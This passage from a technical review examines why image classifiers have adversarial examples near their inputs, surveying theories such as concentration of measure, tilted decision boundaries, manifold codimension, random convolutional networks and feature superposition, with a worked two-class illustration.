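| Data and network | Theoretical limit | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any perturbation |
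|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's distances are about 500 times shorter than the limit, so concentration can't be the main reason they are short. Part of the gap probably comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Fawzi and colleagues also measured distances in z, which requires no such estimate, and there the limit was only 2.4 to 6.4 times the measured values.

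Real photographs may also not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their limit would apply to human vision too, so if small perturbations can't fool people, such a generator can't be a good model of natural images. They partly answer this objection by proving a version of the limit for data that the generator only approximates. In that version, the approximation error adds to the limit on the average distance.

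### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on images varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Rotating the boundary towards a direction with little variation changes few classifications but can bring the boundary much closer to the data. They compare a classifier's boundary with the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining the two class means. If the classifier's boundary also passes through the midpoint but at an angle θ to the bisector, its distance from each class mean is cos θ times the bisector's distance.

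In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Rotating the boundary towards the second direction, from a tilt of 9° to 81°, changes the class of only 0.2% of the images but makes the distances from the images to the boundary about six times shorter.

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise. With regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every example, the boundary tilted by only 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted all the training images, including these outliers, and its boundary tilted so close to ordinary images that faint, noise-like perturbations changed its answers. On the 3s and 7s from MNIST, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4° to 83°, and the cosine of 83° is about an eighth.

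Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The networks in *Adversarial Spheres* and in Kindermans and Staats's study of "excusable" errors trained on tens of millions of correctly labelled examples, and both still had errors close to ordinary inputs. A tilt can also survive training because the data contain no information about it. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier without regularisation, every update to the weights is a combination of training images. If no image has a component in some direction, the classifier's initial weight in that direction never changes. Adding noise to the training images gives them variance in every direction, which may be why it helped so much in the "excusable" study. Tanay and Griffin's analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it is only an analogy for deep networks.

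### Directions that lead away from the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe a similar freedom for curved data. They model each class as a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. A boundary can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still pass very close to it.

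The distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured support this account. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, perturbations that could leave the generator's range were about 30 times shorter than those confined to it. The factor was about 4 on the adversarially trained network and between 2 and 9 on the SVHN networks. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a classifier can, in principle, reduce this gap to a factor of 2 or less by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce.

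Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show why adversarial training fills the space around the data slowly. Suppose the data form a flat two-dimensional sheet in 784 dimensions, and training guarantees the right answer within a ball of fixed radius around each training example. Even if the examples form a regular grid dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the balls fill less than half a percent of the volume within that radius of the sheet.

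The best boundary also depends on the norm. For the spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary under ℓ2 lies 0.15 from both. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the best boundary under ℓ∞ comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere. A network can therefore be weak under one norm because it was successfully trained to resist attacks under another, which may partly explain why the ranking of defended models changes so much between norms.

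A network can classify points correctly even in regions without training examples, so the volume argument shows only how little training guarantees. The mistakes in *Adversarial Spheres* also lay on the spheres, so leaving the data manifold can't explain them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe those spheres as under-sampled and don't claim that every adversarial example lies off the manifold.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, raise another difficulty with the guarantees, which depend on how far the data lie from the best possible boundary. In real datasets, that distance may be extremely small. They conclude from the angles at which lines between images cross decision boundaries that high dimension is not the only cause of networks' vulnerability.

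Bell and colleagues also propose an alternative to boundary distance called persistence, the largest noise level at which a set share of an input's noisy copies, usually 70%, keep its class. Adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images on MNIST and ImageNet. This is unsurprising for minimal perturbations, because adding noise to an input that lies just across a flat boundary returns it to the other side about half the time. The result shows that perturbed images are unstable under noise, but not that outliers are easy to perturb.

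### Convolutional networks before training

Small distances can arise without any training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for two-class convolutional networks with random weights. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, enough positions in the image, fewer and fewer channels from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. For any fixed input x with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the class with probability at least 95%. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values.

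The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The network's output at the input is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The output therefore falls at a rate of at least 2C/3 along the gradient path. Over a distance of 2a/C it falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign changes. With a = 1 and C = 0.5, a path of length 4 lowers the output by at least 1.33. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image with values near 1 or −1 has a length of about 55.

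Previous work had found distances of the same order for fully connected networks and longer ones for convolutional networks. No general proof could establish much shorter distances, because even a linear classifier with random weights typically needs a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d.

The theorem applies to untrained networks, and training can move the boundary much closer or farther away. If pixel values are typically about 0.5, then ‖x‖/√d is also about 0.5, whereas the best attacks find median distances of about 0.1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. On MNIST, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.33, but typical distances on trained networks are about 1.5. These comparisons are rough because the theorem doesn't specify its constants. It does show that the boundary can be close without overfitting or unusual training examples.

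### Features that overlap inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, apply the idea of many small changes to a network's internal features. Through superposition, a layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if each feature is a direction and only a few are active at once. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. The network can usually suppress this interference with a threshold, but an attacker can add up many small amounts of it. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the target, or 0.25 in total.

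Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They measured vulnerability by the increase in reconstruction error, since the models have no classes and hence no decision boundary. They varied how often the features were active, which changes the amount of superposition. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability influence each other.

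Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They could only test whether changing robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because no method exists for changing superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The activity of adversarially trained networks was easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Images from a PGD attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unperturbed images did.

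Reconstruction error is indirect evidence, because activity that varies in fewer directions would probably be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis reply that their hypothesis predicted the result and that they know of no other explanation for it. They accept that superposition may be only one of several causes. Their adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so how the features overlap probably matters too.

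### Why sparse data might expose outliers

Outliers in particular can be vulnerable because few training examples lie near them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state their guarantees for whole datasets, but the same proof works for a single input. Let r be the shortest distance from the data to the best possible boundary, and s the distance from the input to the nearest training example of its class. If adversarial training guarantees the right answer within r of every training example, the input is at least r − s from the classifier's boundary. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example guarantees a larger distance, r − s/2.

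With r = 1, an input at s = 0.2 has a guaranteed distance of 0.8 under adversarial training and 0.9 under the nearest-neighbour rule. For an isolated input at s = 0.9, the guaranteed distances fall to 0.1 and 0.55. At s = 1.2, adversarial training gives no guarantee, while the nearest-neighbour rule still guarantees 0.4. The blind spots that Zhang and colleagues found fit this pattern, since adversarial training protected test images less the farther they were from the training data.

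A weak guarantee does not imply a short distance, though, because the boundary is poorly determined where the data are sparse and may end up farther from an outlier as easily as closer to it.

### An illustration with two classes

The following example is an original illustration, not a result from any study. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with unit variance and means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Suppose a classifier learns a slightly wrong boundary through the origin, with normal vector (cos 20°, sin 20°) instead of (1, 0). A point's distance from this line is |0.940x₁ + 0.342x₂|.

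| Point | Distance from its class mean | Distance to the true boundary | Distance to the tilted boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), typical | 0 | 2 | 1.88 |
| (0.5, 0), ambiguous | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| (5, 0), extreme | 3 | 5 | 4.70 |
| (2, −4), atypical | 4 | 2 | 0.51 |
| (2, 4), atypical | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |

With the true boundary, an input is not vulnerable just because it is rare, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier. Only the ambiguous point is close to the boundary, which is unavoidable because about 12% of the inputs at that position belong to the other class.

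The tilt hardly affects the typical point but cuts the distance from (2, −4) to the boundary by three quarters. It also moves the boundary away from (2, 4), so the average distance of the two atypical points is 1.88, the same as the typical point's. A point farther out, at (2, −6), ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. The tilt raises the overall error rate only from 2.3% to 3.0%, so these changes are hard to detect from ordinary accuracy.

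A two-dimensional example exaggerates how much an error in the boundary's angle changes an outlier's distance to it. Suppose the data have 784 dimensions, all with unit variance, and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between the means of the two classes' training examples. With about 1,500 examples, the boundary's angle will typically be off by 20°, but this error is spread over 783 directions. If an outlier is displaced by 4 in one of those directions, the error in that direction usually changes its distance to the boundary by only about 0.05. A large change requires the boundary to tilt towards that outlier.

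Such a tilt is more likely in directions where the training data vary little. In ordinary linear regression, a displacement adds uncertainty to a prediction in proportion to the number of standard deviations it covers, divided by the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a displacement of 4 adds 0.04 times the noise level if the data have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and 0.4 times the noise level if the standard deviation is 0.1. An outlier is therefore most vulnerable when it differs from the training examples in a way that they rarely differ from one another.

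### Predictions about outliers

The linear argument, concentration and the theorem on random convolutional networks give no reason to expect outliers to be closer to the boundary. In the concentration example, an image whose first coordinate is unusually large is farther from the boundary than most, while unusual values in the other coordinates make no difference. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem holds for any fixed input that meets its conditions, whether or not it looks like a natural image. These results agree with *Adversarial Spheres* and with the "excusable" study's results for standard training.

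If distances scale with ‖x‖/√d, images with little ink should be closer to the boundary than others. That would fit the MNIST "1"s, although their shape may also explain their short distances. Comparing digits with equal amounts of ink would help separate the two explanations.

Tilting and sparse sampling predict that distances vary more for outliers, putting more of them among both the closest and the farthest inputs. The study in which people picked the worst MNIST digits doesn't test this prediction, since many of those digits were ambiguous. A better test would check whether atypical examples with obvious labels are overrepresented among the farthest inputs as well as the closest.

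On a digit network, the feature distances of clothing images vary more than those of digits, as predicted, but they are also shorter on average. A tilt in a random direction wouldn't lower the average, so something else must contribute, such as features that respond less strongly to unfamiliar shapes.

If the decision boundary tilts because of overfitting, removing the training examples that cause the tilt should make ordinary test images more robust. Lee and colleagues found that these images did become more robust when they removed the hardest CIFAR-10 images from training, but they didn't measure whether the boundary had tilted.

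Superposition suggests that an input's vulnerability may depend on how many features it activates rather than on how unusual it is. An input that activates many features already contains a lot of interference, so a small perturbation may push a feature past its threshold. An unusual input that activates only a few features could be more stable than a typical one. Gorton and Lewis did not compare typical and unusual inputs, but one could test this by counting the active features for each image and measuring its distance to the decision boundary.
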